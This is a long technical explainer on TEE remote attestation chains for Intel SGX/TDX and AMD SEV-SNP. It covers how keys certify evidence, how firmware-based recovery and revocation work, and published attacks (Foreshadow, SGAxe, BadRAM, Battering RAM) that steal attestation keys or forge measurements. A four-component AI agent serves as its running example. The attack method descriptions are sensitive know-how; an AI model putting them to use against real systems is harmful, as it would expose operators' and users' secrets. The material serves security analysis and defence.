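# When one trusted execution environment in an attestation chain is broken: effects on composite AI agents, recovery and revocation

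## What an attestation chain proves and what it assumes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates running software from the people and programs in charge of the machine. Disk and network encryption protect data in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server holds data unencrypted in memory while computing on it, so its administrator can read it. With a TEE, the processor encrypts the software's memory under keys that the administrator never gets. A hospital can then process patient records on rented machines, or a company can run its AI model on somebody else's hardware without handing over the model.

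TEEs come in two forms. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, an isolated part of one program. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine with its own operating system.

The adversary is the machine's own operator. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the operator's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and divides the hardware among them) can read and write any memory on the host, change the tables that map a guest's addresses to physical ones, and pause, copy or move the guest at will. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that such a hypervisor can read only ciphertext, and so that the guest gets a fault if the hypervisor swaps a page of memory or restores an old one. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, since the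 operator can always shut the machine down.

A user must still trust AMD's manufacturing and key management, the firmware, the cryptography and the guest's own code. The user must also trust whoever controls physical access to the machine, which is usually the company that runs the hypervisor. As Asad and colleagues point out, the threat model treats that company as an adversary when it runs the hypervisor but trusts it to guard the hardware. The model excludes attacks by someone who opens the machine and fits an interposer, a circuit board between a memory module and its slot that can watch or alter the traffic. Intel and AMD both kept such attacks out of scope on 28 October 2025, when they responded to an interposer attack named TEE.fail. Intel, in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), left its earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged, and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments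 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), planned no mitigation.

### From measurement to verdict

Isolation alone doesn't help a remote customer much, because the customer can't tell a real TEE from an operator's claim to have one. Remote attestation addresses this by having the machine hash the software it has loaded and sign the hash with a key that only genuine hardware should be able to use.

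The hash is the measurement. On SEV-SNP, a small security processor builds it up page by page as it loads the virtual machine, feeding the previous digest into each step. In outline:

$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}(d_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in another order, changes the final measurement. Evidence from SGX or SEV-SNP contains one such measurement. TDX exposes five measurement registers, four of which can change at runtime, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the same hash.

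A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe. A backdoored image passes attestation if its hash is on the accepted list. The SEV-SNP digest covers only the launch state, so it doesn't reflect files mounted, code downloaded or changes made by an intruder after launch. This limit matters a good deal for software whose job is to write and run new code.

The signed statement containing the measurement is the evidence, which Intel calls a quote and AMD calls a report. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties who handle it. An attester produces evidence. A verifier compares it with reference values (the measurements of known good software) and with endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for its hardware. A relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing a decryption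 key. One organisation can have several of these roles. The relying party may forward evidence to a verifier whenever it needs a result, or the attester may obtain a result once, keep it and present it like a passport. Reusing a result saves work, but the result can go out of date.

Evidence can also be stale. To rule out a replay, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement. SEV-SNP reports have a 64-byte field for this purpose, which the guest can fill with any data. A guest can also put the hash of a newly made public key there, which lets a customer tie an encrypted connection to attested software, on the assumption that whoever holds the matching private key is inside the TEE. The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report just now, and the measurement in that report still dates from launch.

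To judge attestation evidence, a verifier needs collateral, which is data the vendor publishes about its own chips. Intel's certification service supplies certificates for individual platforms, lists of revoked certificates, version data for each processor type and the identities of Intel's own enclaves. AMD runs a comparable service. The version data describe the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and microcode that must be sound for the guarantees to hold. A careful verifier rejects evidence from versions with known flaws.

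Attaching an interposer to a machine doesn't change any version number, so the machine's attestation status can stay the same. In a conference poster on TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report taking an Intel signing key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", the fully trusted grade.

### Intel's chain runs through enclaves

A verifier follows signatures back until it reaches a certificate it already holds, which for SGX and TDX is Intel's root certificate. Intel (2025), in its reference for the SGX quote library, describes the links in between:

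1. Each processor contains secrets that Intel roots in hardware fuses. From these, an Intel-signed enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE) derives a private signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK is unique to the processor or platform, to its hardware TCB and to the version of the PCE. Intel publishes a certificate for the public half.
2. A separate Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, generates a key pair of its own, the attestation key, and places a hash of the public half in a hardware report about itself. The PCE signs that report with the PCK.
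3. An application enclave obtains a hardware report with its own measurement, which other enclaves on the same machine can check. The Quoting Enclave checks it and signs it with the attestation key. The result is the quote.

The verifier checks the quote against the attestation key, the attestation key against the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and the PCK certificate against Intel's root. The whole chain depends on the PCK's private key not leaking. According to Intel's glossary, only Intel-signed enclaves can access that key.

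TDX has no root of trust of its own. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that a TD Quoting Enclave (itself an SGX enclave) creates the key that signs a confidential VM's quote, and the PCE certifies that key with the PCK. Attesting a confidential VM therefore depends on SGX, even if the customer never runs an SGX program. Chuang and colleagues exploited this shared dependency by using one PCK to certify signing keys that had never been inside a Quoting Enclave, then using those keys to sign whatever SGX or TDX evidence they wanted.

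### AMD's chain starts in a separate processor

AMD assigns signing to separate hardware, the Secure Processor. This small microcontroller is on the same die as the main cores, but it runs its own firmware and starts before they do. No hypervisor, however privileged, can read its internal state. The Secure Processor measures the guest at launch and later signs the guest's attestation reports.

The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The Secure Processor derives it from the firmware version and a secret fused into the chip, so a firmware update changes the key. Repair by firmware update relies on this property. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a VCEK certificate covers one physical processor at one TCB version. An intermediate AMD key for the product family signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key.

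Cloud providers can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of a VCEK. AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled provider and certifies keys derived from it, and the provider loads such a key onto its machines. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), VLEK certificates have their own intermediate key, and each product, such as the Milan generation of server chips, has its own root. A VLEK certificate contains no chip identifier, but Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK otherwise equivalent to the VCEK. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the certificate also ties a report to a particular cloud provider. A VLEK thus gives the same assurance as a VCEK that the hardware is AMD's, with less information about which chip it is and more about who runs it.

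Once it has the certificates, the verifier checks the chain against a stored copy of AMD's root certificate, consults the revocation list and checks the report's signature. These checks establish only that an AMD chip signed the report. The verifier must also compare the measurement, the minimum firmware version and the nonce with the values it expects, and confirm that debugging is off.

| Key | What it signs | Where it sits |
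|---|---|---|
| Intel PCK | The Quoting Enclave's report on its attestation key | Enclave memory, in the server's main memory |
| Intel attestation key | SGX and TDX quotes | Enclave memory, in the server's main memory |
| AMD VCEK | SEV-SNP reports | AMD Secure Processor |
| AMD VLEK | SEV-SNP reports, in place of the VCEK | AMD Secure Processor |

The last column largely predicts how each chain breaks. The PCE and the Quoting Enclave are programs, so their keys pass through ordinary memory modules. The data are encrypted there, but Sakurai notes that a physical attacker can extract attestation keys from SGX and TDX machines and forge reports.

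AMD's signing keys aren't exposed in that way, and the known theft used only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) ran their own code on the Secure Processor of EPYC Milan chips and extracted the hardware root seed, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. Putting the key in a separate processor moved the weak point from the memory bus to that processor's firmware and fuses.

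An NVIDIA GPU's attestation is a statement that the card is genuine NVIDIA hardware in confidential-computing mode, with its memory encryption active. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds this statement in a TDX quote so that one signature covers both. The link between the two is only as trustworthy as the quote, and Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

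### Three ways for a component to fail

People call a TEE "broken" for quite different reasons, and what a verifier may still believe afterwards depends on which one applies.

**Key theft** is an attack that obtains an attestation key, or the key that certifies one. The thief can then sign evidence with any measurement, for software running on any machine, with no TEE involved. This defeats the most basic claim of attestation, that the evidence comes from genuine TEE hardware. The victim need never have used the machine whose key was stolen. Exposure depends on the verifier's acceptance set, which is all the chips whose evidence it would accept. If a verifier accepts every up-to-date Intel server, one stolen PCK from any of them is enough to fool it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower arrangement in which the verifier stores the keys of particular devices instead of the manufacturer's.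 Their reason is that physical possession of a device makes attacks possible.

In **measurement forgery**, an attacker makes genuine hardware sign a false measurement without extracting the key. The signature is valid, but the verifier can no longer conclude that the software launched on that hardware matches the signed hash. Designers of attestation systems tend to assume this cannot happen. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that nobody can manipulate a TEE into signing false measurements.

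That assumption might fail on SEV-SNP. The signing key is safe inside the Secure Processor, but the guest digest it will sign is stored outside, in an encrypted page of memory that the hypervisor cannot modify as long as the memory protections work. Someone who could alter that page, or restore an old copy of it, would get a false report without needing access to the key. The damage would be narrower than with a stolen key, because the forger has to control the machine that signs the report.

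In **workload secret theft**, an attacker reads an application's own keys or data while its attestation stays valid. The chip is genuine and the right code is running, but someone outside the TEE can read what the software holds. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret Network, a system for private blockchain contracts whose validators share one master key inside SGX enclaves. They read a single node's private key out of its enclave and used it to get the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation keys. On AMD's Zen 5 generation, they extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptography library inside a confidential VM, although those chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor.

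A stolen workload key can expose data. If it is a private key whose matching public key the guest bound into its attestation report, the thief can also answer a customer's connection as though from inside the TEE, and new evidence from the real guest won't reveal the theft.

Whether an attack can steal keys as well as workload secrets depends partly on the architecture. Reading an ordinary enclave's memory yields that enclave's secrets. On Intel machines, the PCE is also an enclave and its secret is the PCK, so the same technique can yield the key that all the platform's evidence depends on. On AMD machines, reading a guest's memory yields only that guest's secrets.

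### An agent in four parts

An AI agent, a system in which a language model plans and carries out a task with the help of software tools, need not be one program on one machine. Suppose that a user gives an agent access to her email and her company's code repository and leaves it to work for several days. It has four components:

- a **planner**, which decides on the next step and calls the other components, in an SEV-SNP confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor;
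- a **model server**, which runs the language model, in a TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU;
- a **sub-agent**, which runs the code that the planner asks for, in an SEV-SNP confidential VM on an older EPYC Milan processor;
- a **key-release service**, in an SGX enclave, which holds the passwords and decryption keys and hands them to another component only after checking its evidence.

The key-release service is the relying party in most of these exchanges, but it is also an attester, because the user has to check it before entrusting it with her passwords. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "composite device" for the general case, in which a verifier can determine a system's trustworthiness only by appraising all its parts. Their example is a router with several slots, whose main slot collects evidence from the others and passes it on. The agent's parts are in different machines, possibly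 under different operators, and their evidence depends on hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

The user has little interest in four separate verdicts. She wants a composite claim, a statement about the whole system that depends on the evidence of several components: *for as long as the agent works on my task, every component runs the published code on genuine hardware, no operator can read or alter what it does with my data, and my passwords and keys are available to these components and nobody else.*

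## Repair by firmware update, 2018 to 2024

Intel designed SGX to recover from processor bugs. Anati (2016) presented Intel's recovery scheme in *SGX TCB Recovery*, twenty months before the attack that made it urgent. In a TCB recovery, the vendor fixes a flaw by updating firmware, issues keys or certificates for the new version and marks the old version as untrusted. A verifier can then tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones.

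### Attestation keys stolen by software

Repair became urgent in August 2018, when Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues reported in *Foreshadow* that they had used software alone to read enclave memory and extract attestation keys from Intel's own enclaves. A processor saves time by running instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed, and discards the results if the check fails. The discarded instructions still leave traces in the cache (a small, fast memory inside the processor), and a program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses. On the affected Intel chips, instructions that would fail the check could still read an enclave's unencrypted data from the cache.

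An enclave's author could do nothing about this. SGX lets the untrusted operating system move enclave pages out of memory and back in, and each move leaves decrypted data in the cache, so an attacker could read an enclave that wasn't running.

The damage went well beyond the attacked machine because of how SGX machines signed quotes at the time. They used a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) rather than the per-platform certificates described earlier. In EPID, each chip has its own private key, but one public key verifies signatures from a whole group of chips. A verifier can therefore tell that a genuine Intel chip signed the quote, but not which one. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin pointed out in *SGAxe* that in EPID's anonymous mode, an attacker with one stolen key could impersonate millions of processors. Intel recommended a different mode, in which signatures from the same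 chip can be linked, giving a service some chance of noticing an impostor.

Intel responded to Foreshadow with new microcode (the processor's updatable low-level code) that flushes the cache when the processor leaves an enclave. It also withheld fully trusted status from machines with hyper-threading enabled, because hyper-threading lets two programs share a core and its cache.

Van Schaik and colleagues then extracted the EPID key from a machine that had all the published fixes, an Intel Core i9-9900K with the latest microcode. Intel's attestation service rated it TRUSTED, the highest status. The operating system stores the EPID key on disk, encrypted under a sealing key that Intel's Quoting Enclave can regenerate. The researchers halted the Quoting Enclave just after it had prepared the sealing key for use, and read the prepared key material from a buffer inside the processor. On average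 they got 148.6 of 176 bytes right. Because AES computes those bytes from one another, they could find and correct the errors, and they recovered the sealing key on a laptop in seconds. They used it to decrypt the EPID key, then built a version of the Quoting Enclave that signs any report without checking it.

The researchers had told Intel about the underlying leak in October 2019. The first results became public on 27 January 2020, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June. For more than four months, anyone could read about a way to extract the contents of enclaves on machines with TRUSTED status from Intel's attestation service. An attestation status reflects the fixes that the vendor has released and begun to enforce, so it can lag well behind what attackers know.

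### How long repairs took to reach machines

Microcode updates don't survive a reboot, so a machine has to load them each time it starts. SGX is designed not to rely on the operating system for this. Intel therefore distributed SGX fixes through motherboard makers, who put them into updates for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so the makers test every product separately, and owners often have to install the update by hand.

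Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured the delay in late 2022 in *SoK*, a survey better known as SGX.Fail. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte, and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix a major SGX vulnerability on a particular product. The median delay after public disclosure ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median vendor took 52 days. These figures understate the delay, because they leave out products that never got a fix and count only to the day a maker posted an update, whether or not anyone installed it. Earlier research cited in the survey found that 78.8% of vulnerabilities in ordinary software had a fix by the day of disclosure.

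Recovery also requires the vendor to start marking unrepaired machines as out of date. In 2022, Intel took much longer to do this than motherboard makers typically took to patch. On 9 August 2022 it disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposes enclave memory. Two months later, its attestation service still rated affected machines TRUSTED, and Intel planned to change this by 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022, or to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops.

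Secret Network, the private blockchain introduced earlier, was exposed during those months. The SGX.Fail team bought a server with an affected Xeon processor and registered it as a node. Proposing blocks on this network requires a large deposit, but running an ordinary node required only a valid attestation. The existing enclaves duly sent the newcomer a copy of the shared master key, and the team extracted it with ÆPIC Leak. That key decrypts the private state of every contract on the network, going back to September 2020. (The team decrypted only its own transactions.)

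Secret Network then blocked machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, using a group number in each quote that reveals the processor type and microcode version. But its protocol made the master key hard to replace, and a new key could protect only future transactions. A TCB recovery restores trust in what a machine signs afterwards, but it doesn't protect secrets that have already leaked.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only licensed software for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, and many of its users would never update a BIOS. CyberLink accepted machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, meaning that they lacked the fix for a known flaw. SGX.Fail could therefore use Foreshadow, by then four years old, to take an attestation key from an unpatched processor. It replaced the Quoting Enclave with a Python script that signed whatever measurement CyberLink expected. CyberLink's server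 sent its disc keys to a program running entirely outside SGX, and SGX.Fail played a disc on a Linux machine with no SGX support.

A service that accepts only repaired machines shuts out customers, sometimes for months, while a service that also accepts unrepaired ones may be sending its secrets to a script impersonating a trusted execution environment. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma. It should be milder in a data centre, where one operator can update all the machines, but attestation is supposed to protect against that same operator.

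### Intel's procedure

Recovery has become routine. From 2018 to 2020, Intel wrote a separate document on attestation for each SGX recovery, and in April 2021 it moved to a single running table. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, which Intel numbers TCB-R 17 to TCB-R 21. Each goes through the same steps:

1. Intel releases an update. It may be microcode, another firmware component, one of Intel's own enclaves or the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs. Some updates still have to come in a BIOS. An operator can load others on a running machine, although an SGX microcode update of this kind requires shutting down every enclave before the new version counts.
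2. The update raises a security version number. The PCK depends on that number, so the repaired platform has a new PCK.
3. The operator requests a certificate for the new key, sending Intel the platform's encrypted identifier and its version numbers. Intel can certify a private key it hasn't received because it derives the public half itself, from the platform's root keys. A server with several processors may first have to send an updated description of itself, and without it the request can fail.
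4. Intel signs and publishes a new version table, called TCB Info. Fortanix's *Act Now Recent Security Changes to Intel Remote Attestation* describes TCB Info as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions are insecure.
5. The verifier compares the versions in the platform's PCK certificate with the table and reads off a status.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the required updates and needs no further action |
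| ConfigurationNeeded | The updates are present, but a setting such as hyper-threading or integrated graphics leaves the platform exposed |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The updates are present, but the enclave's own code must also contain mitigations |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these conditions apply |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a required update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks an update and also has an exposed setting |
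| Revoked | Nobody should trust a platform at this version |

Oasis, a blockchain network, lists these seven values in its verifier code and adds an eighth, Invalid. Revoked is the most serious. *TCB status*, the documentation of a library for checking TDX evidence, reserves Revoked for platforms with critical known vulnerabilities or compromised signing keys. Its example production policy accepts only UpToDate, while its example development policy also accepts SWHardeningNeeded and OutOfDate.

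A policy that accepts only the status UpToDate can reject fully updated platforms. Intel explains that such a platform may have a different status because some safe and unsafe configurations run the same firmware. An operator can clear ConfigurationNeeded by changing the setting. SWHardeningNeeded is harder to resolve because Intel publishes nothing that shows whether a given enclave contains the mitigations, so whoever runs the verifier has to know this about the software behind the measurement.

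For any status other than UpToDate, Intel can list the security advisories that explain it. A relying party might use the list to accept an old version whose only flaw doesn't affect the party's application. This would have been risky with TCB-R 18 and TCB-R 20, because Intel's verification library could leave out advisories about the TDX module. The status itself was correct, and Intel released a fix in late 2025.

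The version table can also be wrong. For TCB-R 19, it at first required a BIOS update on some servers where an update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. After Intel corrected the table, operators had to fetch new PCK certificates, and anyone with a cached copy of the collateral might have had to refresh it. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery onwards its platforms get no positive result under the newest table, just as if they had missed an update. Before that point, Intel may offer further updates for a fee for a limited period.

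### Grace periods

If a new table took effect everywhere at once, many machines would become OutOfDate before their owners could update them. Intel warns that this could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users, and recommends considering a grace period.

In an older version of its guidance, Intel told operators how to delay the switch to new collateral. They could download the old collateral the day before the new collateral appeared and use it until it expired, typically 30 days later. Intel now gives operators far more time. It offers the new table on the day of disclosure to anyone who requests "early" collateral, and makes the same table "standard" 12 months later. A verifier that requests neither gets the standard table.

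Intel disclosed TCB-R 21, which covers flaws in TDX, on 10 February 2026 and scheduled it to become standard on 10 February 2027. If a TDX server has every earlier fix but not this one, a verifier using early collateral in October 2026 would find it OutOfDate, while a verifier using the default setting could find it UpToDate. Each verdict would be correct under the table that verifier used. The twelve months between disclosure and standard status are about seven times the 52-day median that van Schaik and colleagues measured for BIOS patches, though their figure comes from older vulnerabilities and includes many consumer products.

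A relying party that needs secrecy more than availability should therefore request early collateral and decide for itself how much delay to allow. In the agent example, the key-release service would make this choice when verifying the model server, and the user would make it when verifying the key-release service.

### Revoking a single platform

The version table treats all machines of the same type and version alike, so it doesn't help when someone steals a key from one machine, which may have every update installed. For such thefts, vendors use a certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates that the issuer has withdrawn before they expire. The verifier downloads the list and rejects any evidence whose chain includes a listed certificate. Intel can revoke one platform's PCK certificate this way without affecting other platforms. It also refuses to register revoked processors,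 so their owners can't just request new certificates.

EPID made this much slower, because a verifier couldn't identify individual chips to look them up. Intel kept one list of revoked groups, a second of leaked private keys and a third of signatures known to come from compromised chips. For every entry in the third list, an honest machine had to prove that it hadn't made the listed signature, and the verifier had to check the proof. Van Schaik and colleagues found that each entry took the machine about 5 milliseconds and the verifier about 3.

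These costs opened the way to a strange attack, in which someone deliberately gets keys revoked. With about 720,000 entries for one group, an honest machine in that group would need an hour to attest:

$$720{,}000 \times 5\ \text{ms} = 3{,}600\ \text{s}$$

At $50 for a cheap SGX processor, the attack would cost $36 million. SGX.Fail argued that a large organisation could afford this, and that malware could reduce the cost by collecting keys from other people's machines.

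Intel removed its EPID-era attestation service from its SGX attestation guidance in June 2025. Per-platform certificates make revocation a simple lookup but lack the anonymity that EPID offered. They also don't help anyone discover that a key has been stolen. Intel can revoke a certificate only after someone identifies its platform, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may never reveal which platform it came from.

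### AMD's version-bound keys

The VCEK, as described earlier, depends on the firmware version and a secret fused into the chip. The derivation relies on a hash function $H$, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Let $s$ be the secret root seed and $N$ the highest version that the design allows. In simplified form, firmware version $v$ receives the value

$$k_v = H^{\,N-v}(s)$$

where the exponent gives the number of times the chip applies $H$. The VCEK for that version depends on $k_v$. Newer firmware receives a value that the chip has hashed fewer times.

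Suppose that $N$ is 10 and that version 8 has a serious flaw. The two values that matter are:

$$k_9 = H(s), \qquad k_8 = H(H(s)) = H(k_9)$$

If an attacker exploits version 8 and reads everything it holds, including $k_8$, he can sign reports as version 8 at any time, on any machine. When AMD releases version 9, the chip gives it $k_9$, and AMD certifies the matching key. To sign as version 9, the attacker would have to find a value whose hash is $k_8$, which means reversing $H$. He can't do this even if he has controlled the chip for years, so a verifier is safe from him again once it stops accepting versions before 9.

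Version 9 can compute $k_8$ by hashing $k_9$ once, so a flaw in version 9 would expose the older keys too. This does little further harm as long as verifiers reject the old versions.

Repair by firmware update works only if the root seed $s$ stays secret. Anyone who has $s$ can compute the value for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't written yet, and an update can't change $s$ because it is fused into the chip. Shen and Qin extracted this seed from Milan processors.

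Intel's scheme also starts from secrets in the hardware. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies read the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor after several years of work. Ermolov also considers the chip's other SGX root key compromised. heise online judged an attack unlikely, so the report is stronger evidence that such secrets can be extracted than it is that anyone is using them.

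### What server memory encryption gave up

Firmware updates could stop attacks like Foreshadow because the leak was inside the processor. Memory modules are outside the processor, and the protection of data stored in them depends on how the processor encrypts it.

The original SGX encrypted memory with a counter that changed at every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. It stored an authentication code with the data to reveal any alteration, and arranged the counters in a tree whose top never left the processor. If an attacker restored an old block along with its old code and counter, the counters no longer matched the top of the tree and the processor detected the change. SGX therefore guaranteed integrity (nobody had altered the data) and freshness (the data were the latest version written).

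The tree costs storage and extra memory accesses, and the cost grows with the amount of memory it covers. It was tolerable for the small region that the original SGX protected. From about 2021, Intel's server processors extended SGX to as much as a terabyte, and Intel gave up the tree. AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, doesn't have one either. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the encryption guarantees in each design. All four keep data confidential, but they differ in what else they provide:

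| TEE | Encryption mode | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | AES-CTR | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | AES-XTS | No | No |
| TDX | AES-XTS | Yes | No |
| SEV-SNP | AES-XEX | No | No |

The XTS and XEX modes mix the memory address into the encryption. For a block of data $P$ at address $a$, the ciphertext is, in essence,

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $E_K$ is AES under a secret key, $T_a$ is a secret value computed from the address and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. The same data at two addresses give different ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so equal data at an equal address always give equal ciphertext.

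An observer can therefore see when a value recurs. If he learns which ciphertexts correspond to which values, he can read later occurrences without the key. Intel describes such a ciphertext-to-plaintext dictionary in its announcement on TEE.fail. If he can also write to memory, he can restore old values. Suppose a program counts wrong password attempts. He can record the ciphertext when the count is zero, make several guesses and write the old ciphertext back, which the processor decrypts to a valid zero. TDX's authentication code doesn't prevent this if he also restores the old authentication code.

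Intel and AMD relied on access control to make up for the loss. The processor tracks which physical addresses belong to a TEE and restricts what other software can do there. On SGX and TDX machines, for instance, other software that reads such an address gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. These checks work as long as each memory location has only one address.

### BadRAM

In December 2024, De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed a way to give one memory location two addresses. Each memory module carries a chip that reports the module's size to the firmware at startup. The researchers made this chip report a larger size than the module had. The processor then used addresses beyond the module's real size, and the module mapped these extra addresses, called aliases, onto locations that already had an address. The processor protects the original address but not the alias, so privileged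 software can use the alias to read and overwrite a TEE's ciphertext. The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the module only once.

On SEV-SNP this was enough to forge attestation, because the encrypted launch digest is in main memory, outside the Secure Processor. The attacker first launches the virtual machine that the customer expects and records its encrypted digest through an alias. The attacker then launches a backdoored machine and overwrites its digest with the recorded ciphertext. The Secure Processor decrypts the old value and signs it. This is measurement forgery, because the customer gets a genuine signature on the expected measurement while the backdoored machine is running.

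In the agent example, the sub-agent's Milan processor is one of the affected models. A key-release service that checked only the signature and the measurement could release the user's passwords to a backdoored sub-agent.

Intel's newer designs, server SGX and TDX, already had defences. Their firmware checks for aliases at startup. The processor also uses spare bits in error-correcting memory to mark the blocks that belong to a TEE, so it can recognise them even when software reaches them through another address. The original SGX could still use its tree to detect restored data, but an alias would let an attacker see which blocks of ciphertext changed. De Meulemeester and colleagues' complete attack on attestation is against SEV-SNP.

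AMD usually places attacks that need physical access out of scope, but it answered BadRAM with a firmware update. One reason may be that some versions of the attack do not require opening the machine. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published on 10 December 2024, also lists attackers who have full software privileges on a machine with a non-compliant memory module, or who control the root of trust for BIOS updates. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. Its fix makes the machine check for memory aliases at startup, as Intel machines already did.

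The fix covers third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors and needs two updates, one to the platform's startup firmware and one to the SEV firmware. AMD dated the updated versions from July to October 2024, so the repair was ready before the public announcement. Owners still had to get it from their equipment makers as a BIOS update.

A verifier can tell from the evidence whether the fix is in place. The SEV firmware must be at least version 1.55.22 on Milan or 1.55.38 on the fourth-generation chips. The attestation report also has a new bit, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which returns to zero at every system reset and is set to one only after the machine has searched for aliases and found none. A machine with new firmware but a doctored module therefore fails the check, even though its version number would pass. However, a verification policy written before the bulletin would not check this bit.

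The startup check catches BadRAM because the doctored module reports the same false size every time the machine starts. De Meulemeester and colleagues question how much protection such a check can give, because an alias might appear after it has finished. They name two remedies that are more fundamental. One is strong cryptography of the kind that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned for large memories. The other is to integrate the memory tightly with the processor, which limits the memory's size and makes it harder to expand.

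## The memory interposers of autumn 2025

In the four weeks from 30 September 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that a startup check cannot detect. All three use a memory interposer, and no firmware update fixes them. The attacker needs physical access to the inside of the server and control of its operating system or hypervisor, as the machine's operator has.

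Battering RAM comes from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, several of whom also co-wrote BadRAM. WireTap and TEE.fail come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and from Stephan van Schaik, who also co-wrote the SGX.Fail survey.

Researchers had tapped a memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory) before 2025. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded the addresses that an SGX processor requested, which cross the bus unencrypted. The pattern of addresses revealed confidential data from a spell checker and from Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. The equipment seemed too expensive for most attackers. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000, but their own setup for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

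### Battering RAM creates aliases after the startup check

Battering RAM works on DDR4, the generation of server memory before DDR5. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than 50 euros. While the machine starts, the interposer passes every address to the memory module unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases when it checks and allows the TEE to run. The attacker can later switch the interposer to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). From then on, two addresses lead to one location, as in BadRAM. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, calls this runtime memory aliasing.

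Besides the startup check, Intel's server processors had another defence, the marker bit that they store with each block in error-correcting memory. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a 2021 Intel white paper by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, explains how it works. If ordinary software reads a block that an enclave wrote, the processor returns a fixed value. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack on the enclave and disables SGX.

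The marker bit therefore detects an alias that leads into SGX's protected memory from outside. It doesn't distinguish one enclave from another, though, so it doesn't detect an alias between two addresses inside that memory. The machine relies on the startup check to detect those, but Battering RAM creates its aliases after the check has run.

Such an alias can be enough to read another enclave's data, because server SGX encrypts all enclaves under the same key. An attacker who controls an enclave can save a victim's ciphertext, wait until the victim's address is reassigned to the attacker's enclave, and then put the ciphertext back. The key $K$ and the address value $T_a$ in the XTS formula given earlier are the same as when the victim wrote the data, so the processor decrypts the block correctly for the attacker's enclave. In its reply to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel acknowledged that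 the Battering RAM team had gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that attackers could use either method against SGX attestation keys.

On SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own memory key, so ciphertext moved from one virtual machine to another remains unreadable. Battering RAM instead revives BadRAM's measurement forgery, in which the Secure Processor signs a replayed launch digest.

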